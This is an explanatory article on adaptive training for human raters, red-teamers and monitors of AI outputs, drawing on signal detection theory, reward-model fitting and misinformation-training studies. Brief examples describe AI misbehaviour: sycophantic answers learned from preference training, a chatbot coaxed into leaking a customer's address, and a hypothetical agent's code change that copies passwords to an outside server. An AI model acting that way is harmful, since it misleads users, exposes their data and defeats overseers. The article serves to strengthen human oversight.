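# Adaptive training for the people who rate, test and monitor AI outputs

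## Who checks AI outputs, and what adaptive training would change

Adaptive training for AI overseers is a proposed way to teach people who judge the outputs or behaviour of AI systems to catch more errors. Each overseer takes a test that shows which kinds of error they tend to miss, then practises mainly on those kinds. Educational software has used similar methods for decades, but applying them to AI overseers is new and mostly untried.

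Overseers do several jobs. A rater scores or compares AI outputs, often so that a developer can use her judgments in training. She might read two summaries of the same news article and pick the better one. If one summary reads smoothly but gives the wrong year for a court ruling, and she misses the error and picks that summary, her choice enters the training data and training rewards the error.

A red-teamer tries to make a system fail so that its developer can fix the weakness. For example, a red-teamer might try to get a customer-service chatbot to disclose another customer's address by asking a series of questions that each look harmless. The chatbot may give the street in one answer and the house number three answers later. A red-teamer who does not connect the two reports no failure, and the company releases the chatbot without fixing the weakness.

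A monitor watches a stream of outputs or actions for the few that are wrong or harmful. At a software company, the monitor might read the changes that an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, proposes to the company's programs. One change among several hundred might copy customers' passwords to an outside server. Other people's ratings may outweigh one rater's mistake, but the monitor's approval is often the last check, so a harmful action the monitor misses can go through.

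### How a judgement becomes a training signal

Raters' choices affect a model indirectly. *Methodological reflections for AI alignment research using human feedback* (2023) describes how this works for a model that summarises texts. People rate existing summaries, and researchers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those ratings. They then use its scores to train the summariser, because training takes far more judgements than people could supply.

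Where raters compare two outputs, A and B, developers commonly fit the reward model with the Bradley–Terry formula:

P(rater prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

Here r(A) and r(B) are the scores the reward model gives to the two outputs. Fitting adjusts the scores until the predicted probabilities match the raters' choices, so the correctness of A and B affects the scores only through those choices. Suppose raters recognise the correct output in 80% of pairs and guess in the other 20% because their attention lapses. They will choose the correct output 90% of the time, so the reward model will score it higher and training will favour correct outputs. Now suppose A is faulty but longer and better laid out than B, and raters prefer it 60% of the time. The fitted difference r(A) − r(B) is then ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4, in favour of the faulty output. Collecting more ratings from the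 same people will make this estimate more precise but will not correct the error.

Errors that raters share are therefore worse for training than errors they make at random. *Cognitive Science*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, opens with the problem of these systematic errors and lists causes including limited attention, cognitive biases and moral blind spots. One likely result is sycophancy. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues write in *The Cognitive Science of AI Alignment* that AI systems often tell users what they want to hear rather than what is true or good, and they use this as an example of the shallow alignment that preference training produces.

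### Why checking gets harder

The same paper notes that AI agents now produce software that would take a person hours of complex reasoning. Someone with ten minutes to check that software has to skip most of it. The model may also know more than the person checking its work. UK AISI gives the example of a model that writes code for human judges who cannot tell from reading it whether it will run. Scalable oversight is the problem of correctly rewarding an AI system's behaviour when people cannot efficiently judge that behaviour themselves. Proposed solutions try to make the judgement easier. For instance, a second AI model may assist the rater, or two strong models may debate while the rater decides between them. A person still gives the verdict in both cases, so that person's skill still matters.

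Training cannot make every such verdict reliable. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines plans to hand over AI safety research to AI agents. It points out that this research involves many tasks without clear criteria of success, on which human judgement is systematically flawed, and argues that on the hardest of these, human approval does not indicate correctness. Adaptive training has little to offer there, because every practice case needs a trusted reference answer against which to score the overseer. It suits work in which somebody with enough time, expertise or hindsight can establish what was wrong. UK AISI's agenda similarly assumes that the quality of an output is knowable in principle, even when nobody can see it at once.

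### The case that human supervision is a neglected bottleneck

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue in *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the same institute, that human judgement enters at every stage of making an AI system behave as people want. People curate the training data, express the preferences from which the model learns, audit the system and oversee it at work. The paper describes the cognitive and social properties of these judgements as "strikingly under-examined". *Building Intelligent User Interfaces for Human-AI Alignment* (2026), written from the perspective of interface design, similarly argues that researchers have put much more effort into training algorithms than into how people can give good feedback.

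Voudouris and colleagues name five bottlenecks:

- people's judgements are biased and shift with the context
- people hold different values and dispute them
- nobody can attend to more than a small part of what AI systems produce
- people find it hard to work out what would have happened under other conditions
- a person can verify only as much as his or her expertise allows

Adaptive training would help with some of these problems more than others. It could help most with bias, because a practice case can show a rater that an answer she admired was wrong. It may help with verification when the missing expertise is a check that a person can learn in an afternoon, but hardly at all when it takes a doctorate. It might keep monitors more alert, but it will not let them read ten times as much. It is the wrong tool for contested values, where raters disagree because they want different things.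 No reference answer exists in those cases, so marking one side as mistaken would only teach conformity.

UK AISI's agenda turns the general case into questions that an experiment could answer. It asks whether developers should give more weight to confident ratings or to raters whose confidence is usually justified, and whether it helps to pool several raters' verdicts or let raters talk before they decide. Non-experts can partly judge a human expert's trustworthiness from tone and crispness, and the agenda asks whether comparable signals exist for AI models. It also asks whether raters who get help from weaker AI systems ignore that help or follow it uncritically. Only one of the eight questions about raters concerns something they might learn, namely how much time a given choice deserves. The others mostly concern the conditions around the rater: who else takes part, what help is available,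 and how the developer combines the answers.

The agenda separately covers human auditors, who act as monitors. In the expected setup, automated filters first sort an AI system's actions, and people confirm any costly intervention. These auditors may not know the code they are reviewing. Nearly everything they see may also be fine, which makes it hard to stay alert for the rare failure.

### What evaluators respond to

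Several studies suggest that raters' errors follow a pattern that training could target, because raters respond to recognisable surface features of an answer. *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) analysed 29,347 ratings that 1,396 people gave in late 2023 to responses from 21 language models. Participants had first stated how much they cared about each of several qualities, and on average they put helpfulness and factual accuracy at the top. Among responses to the same prompt, three features that the survey had not asked about (length, formatting and refusal language) predicted the ratings at least as well as the study's text measures of the stated qualities did.

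This does not prove that length misled anyone. A longer answer may be more complete, and a text measure of "factual" or "helpful" only roughly approximates what a reader perceives. *What Wins a Vote?* (2026), a study of a French public website where visitors vote between two anonymous AI answers, describes the same ambiguity in earlier research. When analysts adjusted the rankings of another such site for length and formatting, the rankings changed, but the analysts could not tell whether style was a bias or a genuine sign of quality. Votes alone will not settle that question, because somebody has to know which answers were wrong.

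Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues (2025), in *Plausibility as Failure*, studied errors directly, though on a very small scale. Three academics evaluated chatbot answers over three rounds, and two analysts then assessed the same answers and reviewed the evaluators' comments. The evaluators tended to treat density, formal structure and many references as signs of quality, whether or not the references were relevant. For the last round, the researchers wrote questions about things that did not exist, such as changes to a UNESCO charter on AI education. Google's chatbot Gemini correctly answered that there was no such charter but then listed changes anyway, and none of the three evaluators reported the problem. The evaluators also disagreed with one another. For an answer about planning a train journey, one gave the lowest score for relevance, another the middle score and the third the highest.

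Over the first two rounds, these evaluators became familiar with the criteria but did not clearly become more accurate. This suggests that experience may not be a substitute for training. The evidence is weak, though, because the researchers changed both the questions and the scoring forms between rounds, so the study could not measure learning properly.

Other evidence on citations points the opposite way. *On the Role of Citations in Preference Data* (Hou, Daumé and colleagues, 2026) studied 12,249 comparisons in which 102 researchers chose between two AI answers to a scientific question. An extra standard deviation in the number of citations went with a chance of winning that was 3.5 percentage points lower. More varied sources went with a chance 1.8 points higher, and length had no significant effect. In a second, much smaller set of comparisons, judges who had doctorates or were working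 towards them also penalised answers whose citations did not match the reference list. These people could open the cited sources and were judging research questions, whereas the participants in Chen and colleagues' data were crowdworkers, many of them talking to a chatbot about whatever they liked.

How much length and citations sway a judgment seems to depend on who is judging and what they can look up. Even within a single group, Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much weight participants gave to several concrete features, length above all. This is encouraging for adaptive training, which would be pointless if everyone had the same weaknesses. But a participant typically held only six conversations, too few to estimate any one person's weights well. Preferences are not the same thing as missed errors, but finding which errors a person tends to miss is likely to take a good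 deal of testing too, even if the tendency is real.

### The adaptive loop

The usual preparation for oversight work does not account for such profiles. An organisation gives its overseers written guidelines and a quiz they must pass before starting, and a supervisor later spot-checks some of their work. Adaptive training would replace this one-time process with a loop of five steps.

1. Test. The overseer judges a set of outputs for which the trainers hold reference answers. Some contain planted errors, which the trainers have put in on purpose and whose place they know. Others are sound, so that nobody can do well by flagging everything.
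2. Locate the misses. The trainers sort the results by error type, meaning a class of errors that the same check would catch.
3. Practise. The overseer works through new cases, mostly of the types that he or she missed, and learns after each one what was wrong and how to find it.
4. Retest. The overseer judges fresh outputs, so that remembering the practice cases is no help.
5. Update. The trainers revise their estimate of what this person can catch, choose the next practice cases accordingly, and return to the third step.

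An imaginary rater judges forty answers. She flags seven of the eight that contain an arithmetic slip and seven of the eight that leave part of the question unanswered, but only two of the eight in which a citation does not support its claim. She correctly passes fifteen of the sixteen sound answers. Her practice would consist mostly of opening sources and checking whether they support the sentences that cite them. If she catches most of the bad citations on the retest, the trainers move on to whichever error type is now her weakest and return to citations occasionally. A colleague who checks every source but never redoes a sum would get a different course.

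Under the usual practice, both would read the same guidelines. The one who overlooks bad citations would learn what a bad citation is, but not that she misses them. She wouldn't learn this from the quiz either, because she judged 31 of the 40 answers correctly (77.5%) and would pass at a threshold of 75%. Spot checks might eventually reveal the gap, but they are inefficient when errors are rare. If one output in a hundred is faulty and a supervisor re-reads fifty, there is a 60% chance that none of them is faulty, in which case the supervisor would learn nothing about what the overseer misses.

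Researchers have tested the parts of this loop separately, mostly in education, inspection work and crowdsourcing, where many people do small paid tasks online. No known trial has tested the whole loop on people who oversee AI. It could fail in several ways. If most overseers miss the same errors, one good course for everybody would work as well and cost less. If they miss different errors but a test of reasonable length can't show which, trainers will be choosing practice cases more or less at random. Overseers may also become very good at catching the errors covered in the course but no better at catching others.

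The European Union's AI Act will soon require organisations that deploy high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the "necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", according to the European Commission's *Article 26* page. Overseers should also be able to interpret outputs correctly and stay aware of their tendency to overtrust them, according to the summary of Article 14 in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025). *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed these rules to 2 December 2027 for the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI that falls under the product laws in Annex I. Article 26 does not specify what the training should contain or how to establish that it worked.

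## Measuring whether a person catches errors

Percent correct combines two kinds of mistake, missing errors and rejecting good work. The imaginary rater who overlooks bad citations judged 31 of 40 answers correctly. She passed 15 of the 16 sound answers but flagged only 16 of the 24 faulty ones, missing a third of the errors. A colleague who flags all 24 faulty answers also scores 31 if she rejects nine of the sound ones, which is more than half. Percent correct also depends on the proportion of faulty items in the test. If 1 output in 100 is faulty, a monitor who approves everything unread is right 99% of the time.

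Agreement between raters can be measured without reference answers, but raters who share a blind spot can agree on a wrong answer. In *EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026), twelve people with teaching experience scored educational videos. The narration of one video on meiosis, the cell division that produces eggs and sperm, put DNA copying in the wrong phase, and all twelve accepted the explanation as essentially correct. When they later saw an AI judge's scores, their agreement rose from 0.38 to 0.50 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People who have just read the same opinion may well agree more whether or not it is right.

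### Separating skill from suspicion

Signal detection theory distinguishes missed errors from false alarms. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) proposed it as a framework for human oversight of AI, covering both inaccurate and unfair outputs.

The theory supposes that every output arouses some amount of suspicion in the overseer. Sound outputs vary in how suspicious they look, and so do faulty ones, but the faulty ones look worse on average. The overseer flags whatever exceeds her flagging threshold. If suspicion follows a normal curve for each kind of output, and the two curves have the same width, then the catch rate H and the false alarm rate F are enough to work out both her skill and her threshold:

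d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The function z turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Discrimination, d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves. It is 0 for someone who flags sound outputs as often as faulty ones. The threshold, c, is measured from the midpoint between the curves. It is positive for people who are reluctant to flag and negative for people who flag readily.

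Dong and colleagues' experiment provides real rates for these formulas. Their AI judge, EduPanel, scores teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. The experts first scored twelve videos on ten such qualities without help. They then saw the AI's scores and reasons, rated their agreement with each score on a five-point scale, and could revise their own scores. The researchers had replaced some of the AI's scores with wrong ones, at least two points away from the original. They analyzed 26 of these planted errors, after discarding those that an expert could not have verified from the video. The experts knew that the AI could be wrong, but not that anyone had altered its scores. For comparison, the researchers used 80 unaltered scores within one point of the reference answer.

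If an agreement rating of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and raised false alarms on 10% of the correct scores. Since z(0.44) is −0.151 and z(0.10) is −1.282, d′ is 1.13 and c is 0.72.

Suppose a trainee who starts at those rates catches 70% of errors after a course, but now also flags 27% of sound outputs. Since z(0.70) is 0.524 and z(0.27) is −0.613, her d′ is 1.14. She is no better than before at telling faulty outputs from sound ones, and only her threshold for flagging has changed. If the 70% were reported alone, it would look like a large improvement.

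| | Experts in EduPanel | Imaginary trainee after the course |
|---|---|---|
| Catch rate | 44% | 70% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 27% |
| Discrimination, d′ | 1.13 | 1.14 |
| Threshold, c | 0.72 | 0.04 |
| Percent correct if half the outputs are faulty | 67% | 72% |
| Percent correct if 1 output in 100 is faulty | 90% | 73% |

Percent correct would show the course to be a modest success on a balanced test and a disaster on a realistic stream of work.

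The formulas depend on the widths being equal. If the widths differ, d′ changes with the threshold, as Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2023) point out in *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News*. They recommend measuring the area under the ROC curve instead, which doesn't require equal widths. Overseers rate each output on a scale, and the analyst treats every point on the scale as a possible threshold and plots the catch rate against the false alarm rate at each one. The area under this curve is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect discrimination. For the EduPanel experts it was 0.77, and a d′ of 1.13 implies 0.79, so using the simple formula made little difference in this case. A trainer can calculate both measures by asking overseers to rate "how suspicious is this?" on a scale instead of asking "is this wrong?"

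Both measures depend on the errors in the test as well as on the person. The experts caught 29% of planted scores that were two points off, 41% of those three points off and 55% of those four points off, so anyone would appear to improve if the second test contained larger errors than the first. Another weakness of this study is that a single researcher settled the reference answers after reading the AI's comments, though the area hardly changed when Dong and colleagues built the reference answers in four other ways.

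A low d′ can also reflect missing information rather than a problem with the overseer. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which also treats monitoring as signal detection, lists three requirements: the relevant information must be available, and the monitor must notice it and interpret it correctly. Training can help her notice and interpret information, but if the interface won't let her open a cited source, she will miss bad citations however well she has learned to check them.

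A person who correctly flags an error may still leave their own rating unchanged. The EduPanel experts revised 21% of their own ratings where the AI's score was a planted error and 17% where it was correct. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognise a bad output without changing their own ratings. That was often the right choice in this experiment, because each expert had reached a rating before seeing the AI's. But when a rater's scores go into training data, a doubt that isn't reflected in her final score has no effect on the model. A test for raters should therefore record the final score as well as the flag.

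### What a flag is worth when errors are rare

Suppose a monitor with the experts' rates reads 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are faulty. She flags 44 of the faulty outputs and 990 of the 9,900 sound ones, so 44 of her 1,034 flags are right, or about 4%. If half the outputs were faulty, 81% of her flags would be right. So a test with many planted errors will make her flags look far more reliable than they would be at work. It may also overstate her catch rate, because people tend to miss more errors when errors are rare.

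A stricter threshold does not solve the problem. If her d′ stayed at 1.13, she would have to flag so rarely to get half her flags right in this stream that she would catch fewer than one in a thousand faulty outputs, assuming the normal curves are still accurate that far out. She would need a d′ of about 2.5 to get half her flags right and still catch 44% of errors.

Whether 4% is acceptable depends on what mistakes cost. Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, give the standard rule for the best threshold in a test of how well people check AI work. The overseer should flag an output when its appearance is at least β\* times as likely for a faulty output as for a sound one, where

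β\* = [P(sound) / P(faulty)] × [(V_CR + C_FA) / (V_H + C_M)]

V_CR is the value of correctly passing a sound output and V_H the value of catching a faulty one, while C_FA and C_M are the penalties for a false alarm and a miss. If 1 output in 100 is faulty and the stakes are equal for sound and faulty outputs, β\* is 99. The ratio at a threshold is e^(d′c), which is about 2.2 for the experts. With 1% of outputs faulty, the experts' threshold would be best if the stakes on a faulty output were about 44 times those on a sound one. The trainee's new threshold would be best if they were about 94 times as high.

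So a lower threshold can be a real improvement, for instance for a monitor who watches for stolen passwords. But a supervisor may be able to lower the threshold by telling people to flag more, which costs much less than a course. Training therefore has to be justified mainly by gains in d′.

### How many cases a test needs

The standard error of a catch rate H is √[H(1 − H)/n], where n is the number of faulty outputs in the test. If H is 0.44 and n is 50, the standard error is 7 percentage points and the 95% range is about 30% to 58%. The standard error of the difference between two such tests, one before training and one after, is about 10 points, so one person would have to improve by about 20 points before chance became an unlikely explanation. With 50 faulty and 50 sound outputs, the standard error of d′ is about 0.3, and halving it takes four times as many cases. If the 50 faulty outputs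 are divided equally among five error types, the standard error of the catch rate for each type is about 16 points, which is a serious problem for adaptive training because it depends on knowing which types a person misses.

Short tests also produce perfect scores, for which the formula can't give a finite d′. The colleague who flagged all 24 faulty answers has a catch rate of 1, and z(1) is infinite. Peh et al. use a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of catches and 1 to the number of faulty outputs, and does the same for false alarms and sound outputs. Her catch rate becomes 24.5/25 and her false alarm rate 9.5/17, so her d′ is 1.91. The rater who overlooks citations gets 1.76 after the same correction. That difference is not meaningful with so few cases, but their thresholds, at −1.10 and 0.47, are far apart.

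### Games that teach people to spot misinformation

Misinformation researchers have already had to ask whether training produces skill or suspicion. In *Bad News*, a free browser game, the player takes the role of a fake news producer and spends about 15 minutes gaining followers with six techniques, such as impersonation and conspiracy theories. The developers compare the game to a vaccine because a weak dose of manipulation should build resistance to the real thing. *Good News about Bad News* (Basol, Roozenbeek and van der Linden, 2020) reported a randomised trial in which the game had an effect of 0.60 standard deviations on how reliable people thought misleading posts were.

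The participants had also rated true posts, but the article did not report those ratings. Modirrousta-Galian and Higham reanalyzed the data with those ratings included. The players' area under the ROC curve had risen only from 0.73 to 0.75, an effect of 0.09 that was not statistically significant. Their readiness to call any post false had risen by 0.47 standard deviations.

Modirrousta-Galian and Higham then combined five published studies of *Bad News* and a similar game about COVID-19, *Go Viral!*. Players improved in discrimination by 0.17 standard deviations on average, which would have looked like a significant effect without a control group. The control groups, who had played Tetris or nothing, improved by 0.09, which was not significantly less. The shift towards calling news false was significantly larger among players (0.57) than among controls (0.16).

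Proponents of the games disagree. Simchon, Zipori and colleagues (2025), in *A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation*, reanalysed 33 experiments, some of which used videos instead of games, with 37,025 participants in total. They found that training improved discrimination without increasing general suspicion. They used the same kind of method as the critics, on much more data. Stafford, in *Helping people spot misinformation*, thinks better of the training as a result, but notes that all the experiments came from the research group's own studies. If the false items were unrealistically easy to recognise, for example, all the experiments could share this flaw, and adding more like them would not remove it. Stafford also cites an independent study from 2024 in which training made people more sceptical without improving their discrimination.

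One of the more impressive results for *Bad News* came from India, where 1,002 participants improved in discrimination by 0.45 standard deviations. They all rated one set of headlines before the game and another after it, so the second set may simply have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, repeated the experiment with 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discrimination did not change significantly (the effect was 0.04), and neither did suspicion. This trial had no control group, each test contained only two true and six false headlines, and the sample was too small to exclude a slight benefit.

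Practice with feedback is closer to adaptive training than the games are. In *Feedback Exercises Boost Discernment of Misinformation for Gamified Inoculation Interventions* (Leder, Schellinger and colleagues, 2024), 191 people played *Bad News* and then rated twelve new posts. A randomly chosen half learned after each post whether it was real and which manipulation technique it used. A week later, relative to their ratings before the game, this half rated false posts as less reliable and real posts as more reliable than the other half did. General suspicion would have lowered ratings of real posts too, so it cannot explain this result. A second randomised experiment also found better judgement of both kinds of post. In the first experiment, however, participants received positive feedback only for ratings near the ends of the scale, which may have taught them to give more extreme answers.

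Other results are less encouraging. Leder and colleagues also built feedback exercises into the public version of *Bad News*, in an experiment with 2,558 players. According to Seabrooke and colleagues, players who did the exercises gained only 0.06 standard deviations in discrimination, while those who played the game alone showed no significant change (−0.05). *Effects of inductive learning and gamification on news veracity discernment* (Modirrousta-Galian, Higham and Seabrooke, 2023) randomly assigned 282 people to groups that included practice on true and fake headlines with feedback, *Bad News* and no training. The groups did not differ significantly in discrimination. All of this evidence comes from research on misinformation and may not carry over to overseers, because a headline takes seconds to judge and an overseer may need to open sources or run code. Still, it gives no reason to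 assume that practice with feedback will raise d′, so that needs to be tested in a trial on overseers.

### A minimum design for a training trial

The disputed results in this research mostly trace back to gaps in the design of the experiments. A trial of adaptive training for overseers needs at least these five features:

- Random assignment. In four of Leder and colleagues' six experiments, people who played at different times got different versions of the game, so the groups may have differed from the start.
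- A control group with equal practice time. Seabrooke and colleagues point out that Tetris is a poor control because it does not expose anyone to news. In a trial of adaptive training, the control group should practise for as long, with the same feedback, on cases drawn at random. Any difference then shows what adapting the cases adds. A third group that does unrelated work would show whether practice helps at all.
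- New items at the post-test. Half of each group should take version A first and half version B, so that a difference in difficulty cancels out.
- Sound outputs as well as faulty ones, including some that look wrong. Peh and colleagues place true but surprising statements beside the errors.
- A delayed test, a week or more after the practice, with items matched in difficulty to the earlier ones. In one of the reanalysed studies, *Go Viral!* players discriminated better after a week, but so did people who had played Tetris, and Modirrousta-Galian and Higham put this down to easier items.

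The researchers should name d′ or the area under the curve as the main outcome before they collect data, and report the threshold separately. Some of the post-test errors should be of types that the practice never covered. The trial also has to be large. Seabrooke and colleagues calculated that they needed 147 people for a 95% chance of detecting a change of 0.30 standard deviations when each person is tested before and after training. Detecting a difference of that size between two separate groups on a single test, with the same chance, takes about 290 people per group.

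## Choosing which errors to teach and building the practice cases

Adaptive practice needs a list of error types and a stock of cases for each type. The list has to be short because the trainers must test every overseer on every type. A test with 50 faulty outputs gives only imprecise results for each type when there are five types, and with twenty types it would have only two or three outputs for each.

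### Grouping errors by the check that exposes them

Trainers start with faulty outputs and a note on what is wrong with each. They can collect these from complaints and spot checks, or ask experts to review a sample. In *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (Martin-Boyle, Humphreys and colleagues, 2026), two scientists wrote 68 questions about their own papers and commented on the answers of an AI system built on a small open model. The scientists and a model developer then labelled each comment in their own words. This produced 49 different labels, 15 of them only from the scientists and 14 only from the developer. Over three meetings, the team merged the labels into a scheme that now has seven categories and 20 error patterns.

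The team dropped the label "misleading" because many different errors can mislead a reader. The label is also little help in training, since an overseer can't tell from it where to look. A useful error type groups errors that the same check would find. An invented journal name and an invented author look like different errors, but they belong together because looking up the reference exposes both. The scheme separates timelines that omit an event from those that put events in the wrong order, because the two need different checks even though they look alike.

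Martin-Boyle and her team then asked ten other scientists to judge answers about their own papers, first freely and then with a checklist of 34 questions based on the scheme. Only one noticed fabricated citation details without help, whereas eight found some with the checklist, although seeing the answers a second time may explain part of the increase. These scientists knew how to check a reference but mostly had not thought to do it, and a short course could close that kind of gap. Because the full checklist tired them, the team suggests software that would learn which errors an expert tends to miss, show those checks first and withdraw them as the expert improves, but has not built it.

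A language model can do the first sorting when there are thousands of errors. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) sampled about 7,000 wrong answers from 83 models on 35 datasets. For each answer, an analyst model listed what a correct solution needed and labelled the first major error. It then merged the labels into 17 categories. The categories group errors by cause because a question's topic doesn't show what went wrong. A model may fail a question on differential equations because it misread the question, miscalculated or applied the wrong rule, and an overseer would need a different check for each.

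Some of the resulting categories are ready to teach. The second most common, a missing required element, calls for comparing the answer with everything the question asked for. The most common, faulty logical reasoning, is too vague to teach, because "look for bad logic" is not a check anyone can practise. Trainers would have to split it into narrower types or leave it out. They would also need to read a sample of the sorted cases, because some apparent model errors are mistakes in the dataset's answer key.

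### Coverage and error ratio

Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, propose two measures for deciding which groups are worth teaching. Let D_w be the set of cases that a model gets wrong, D_c the set that it gets right, and G a group of cases with something in common, such as their subject. Then

coverage(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |D_w|

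error ratio(G) = |G ∩ D_w| / |G ∩ D_c|

where the bars mean "the number of cases in". Coverage is the share of all the model's errors that fall in the group. The error ratio compares wrong with right answers inside the group, so a ratio of 0.5 means one wrong answer for every two right ones, or an error rate of one third.

Suppose a model gives 1,000 answers, of which 200 are wrong. Three overlapping groups might look like this:

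| Group | Wrong | Right | Coverage | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers that cite a court ruling | 30 | 60 | 15% | 0.50 |
| Answers that convert units | 6 | 3 | 3% | 2.00 |
| Answers to "complex" questions | 150 | 450 | 75% | 0.33 |

The "complex" group contains most of the errors, but its error rate of 25% is only slightly above the overall 20%, and few people would agree on which questions belong in it. Unit conversions usually go wrong but are rare. Court rulings are the best candidate. Stringham and colleagues used a minimum error ratio of 0.5 but leave the choice to whoever runs the training. They note that a ratio of 0.33 may justify a warning in medical diagnosis, and that a highly accurate model may have no groups with high ratios.

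An overseer needs more than a warning about a group of answers. If she flags every answer that cites a ruling, she catches 30 of the 200 errors and wrongly flags 60 of the 800 sound answers, which gives a d′ of only 0.40. If she opens each ruling and compares it with the answer, she can flag the 30 and pass the 60. Trainers can use the two measures to find where errors are concentrated, but the lesson has to teach overseers how to check the answers.

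Coverage also gives every error equal weight. People training a monitor might keep a very rare type of error in the lessons, such as code that steals passwords, because a single miss would do so much harm. Neither measure accounts for what people already catch. If every overseer already notices bad unit conversions, a lesson on them is wasted, however common they are.

### Does it help to teach people where a model fails?

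An earlier project, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar, Lee and colleagues, 2023), chose its lessons according to people's mistakes. It first recorded how people performed alone and when they relied on an AI system's advice. An algorithm then searched for groups of similar tasks on which people relied on the AI too much or too little. It rejected groups that were very small or very large, and groups whose tasks differed in whether people should trust the AI. A language model described each group and refined the description using similar tasks outside the group.

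Each lesson began with a task from one group. The participant answered it and learned whether she and the AI had been right. She then read the group's description and advice, and could look through more examples. At the end, she repeated the lessons she had got wrong.

The lessons helped with one task but not another. In the first, people looked for traffic lights in blurred road images with an AI's help. Those who took the lessons were right 82.6% of the time, compared with 77.2% for those who didn't, with about 50 people in each condition. People who took a simpler course, which used groups from another algorithm and gave no descriptions, were right 80.4% of the time, so it is unclear how much the descriptions contributed. The other task used MMLU, a large collection of multiple-choice exam questions, with answers and short explanations from GPT-3.5. Accuracy was 74.4% with the lessons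 and 75.0% without. Mozannar and colleagues suggest that the lessons didn't help here because GPT-3.5 was much better at these questions than people working alone (73% against 53%), and because its explanations often already showed uncertainty.

Stringham and colleagues looked for other reasons by dividing the approach into four stages:

1. Choose a model and a dataset, and separate the model's wrong answers from its right ones.
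2. Use an automatic method to describe what the wrong answers have in common.
3. Turn the descriptions into guidelines about when not to use the model, and teach them to people.
4. Measure whether the teaching worked.

They first ruled out a lack of error patterns as the problem, using groups that people had already labelled, such as the subjects in MMLU and the curriculum standards attached to 4,900 school mathematics problems. On the school problems, five groups had an error ratio of at least 0.5 for GPT-3.5, and together they covered 37.6% of its errors. Every mathematics subject in MMLU met the same threshold.

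The second stage looked weaker. The researchers tried four automatic methods on these known groups, and a language model scored how well the best description matched each group, from 1 (no match) to 5 (perfect). They judged that descriptions scoring 4 were generally detailed enough to teach, while those scoring 3 often left out something important. The simplest method was to give GPT-4o all the wrong answers and ask what they had in common. Its average score ranged from 2.2 to 4.5, depending on the model, the dataset and whether GPT-4o also saw the model's reasoning. The method from Mozannar's project never scored above 3.25. The scores measure only whether a method recovered the known groups, so a method could also invent false patterns without losing points. A language model can draft a list of error types, but a person should test each description on cases inside and outside the group.

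Mozannar's team had measured how often the person and the AI together reached the right answer. For their last stage, Stringham and colleagues instead asked participants only whether they would use the model for a question, would not use it or were uncertain. Twenty people did this for 20 questions, took lessons based on the earlier project's descriptions, and did it again. Eighteen became better at anticipating where the model would fail, and the average improvement was large (d = 0.88, meaning 0.88 standard deviations).

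The two studies may have produced different results because they used different measures. Suppose a participant learns that GPT-3.5 is bad at abstract algebra. She now rightly distrusts its answers, but if she can't do abstract algebra either, the answers she gives will be no better than before. Her score on the new measure would improve, but team accuracy would not. The new measure is also closer to a monitor's job, since a monitor can stop a doubtful output or pass it on without knowing the right answer. It still differs from oversight, because participants decided whether to consult the model, not whether a particular answer was wrong.

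The study is weak evidence that the lessons worked. It had no control group, and participants saw the same 20 questions before and after the lessons, so some of them might have improved just by thinking about the questions twice. The participants were doctoral students in language technology and their friends. The researchers recruited people they knew after crowdworkers in a pilot gave nonsensical reasons and misunderstood the task.

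The scoring may have inflated the result too. Five of the 20 questions fitted none of the descriptions, and the correct answer was to say so. Nobody could have done this before seeing the descriptions, so accuracy on these questions started at 0. It rose to 0.63, which would add about 0.16 to overall accuracy. The average overall gain was 0.20 among people without a graduate background in computer science and 0.11 among the rest, so most of it may have come from these five questions.

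The lessons reduced accuracy on some subjects, from 0.64 to 0.12 on questions about moral scenarios and from 0.50 to 0.08 on questions about machine learning. No description mentioned either subject, but one said that the model usually succeeds on questions related to sociology, and participants seem to have applied this to moral scenarios. They expected the model to fail on 16 of about 25 such questions before the lessons and on only three afterwards. Another description warned about mathematical questions with quantitative calculations, and participants probably extended that warning to machine learning. The numbers of answers are small, but overseers could plausibly make the same mistake. Someone who has just learned that a model often misquotes court rulings may begin to distrust every legal answer, or become less careful about everything else. Trainers can guard against this by including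 near misses, which are cases that resemble the error type but that the lesson doesn't apply to.

### Planted errors or natural ones

Once trainers have their list, they need outputs that contain each type of error. If they plant the errors themselves, they know the correct answers and can make as many cases as they need. Natural errors are realistic, but someone has to find them first, and experts may disagree about whether they are errors at all.

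A good recipe for planting an error also determines how an overseer can check for it. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026), a study of AI systems that review scientific manuscripts, used such recipes. One changes a figure in the abstract so that it no longer matches the results. Another turns "performs comparably to prior methods" into a claim of superiority, and a third reverses a trend in the text but leaves the table that shows it unchanged. Because the evidence against each error is in the same document, overseers can find the error without specialist knowledge, and trainers can show them the evidence afterwards. However, overseers would practise only on contradictions, and an AI system can also give the same false figure throughout a document.

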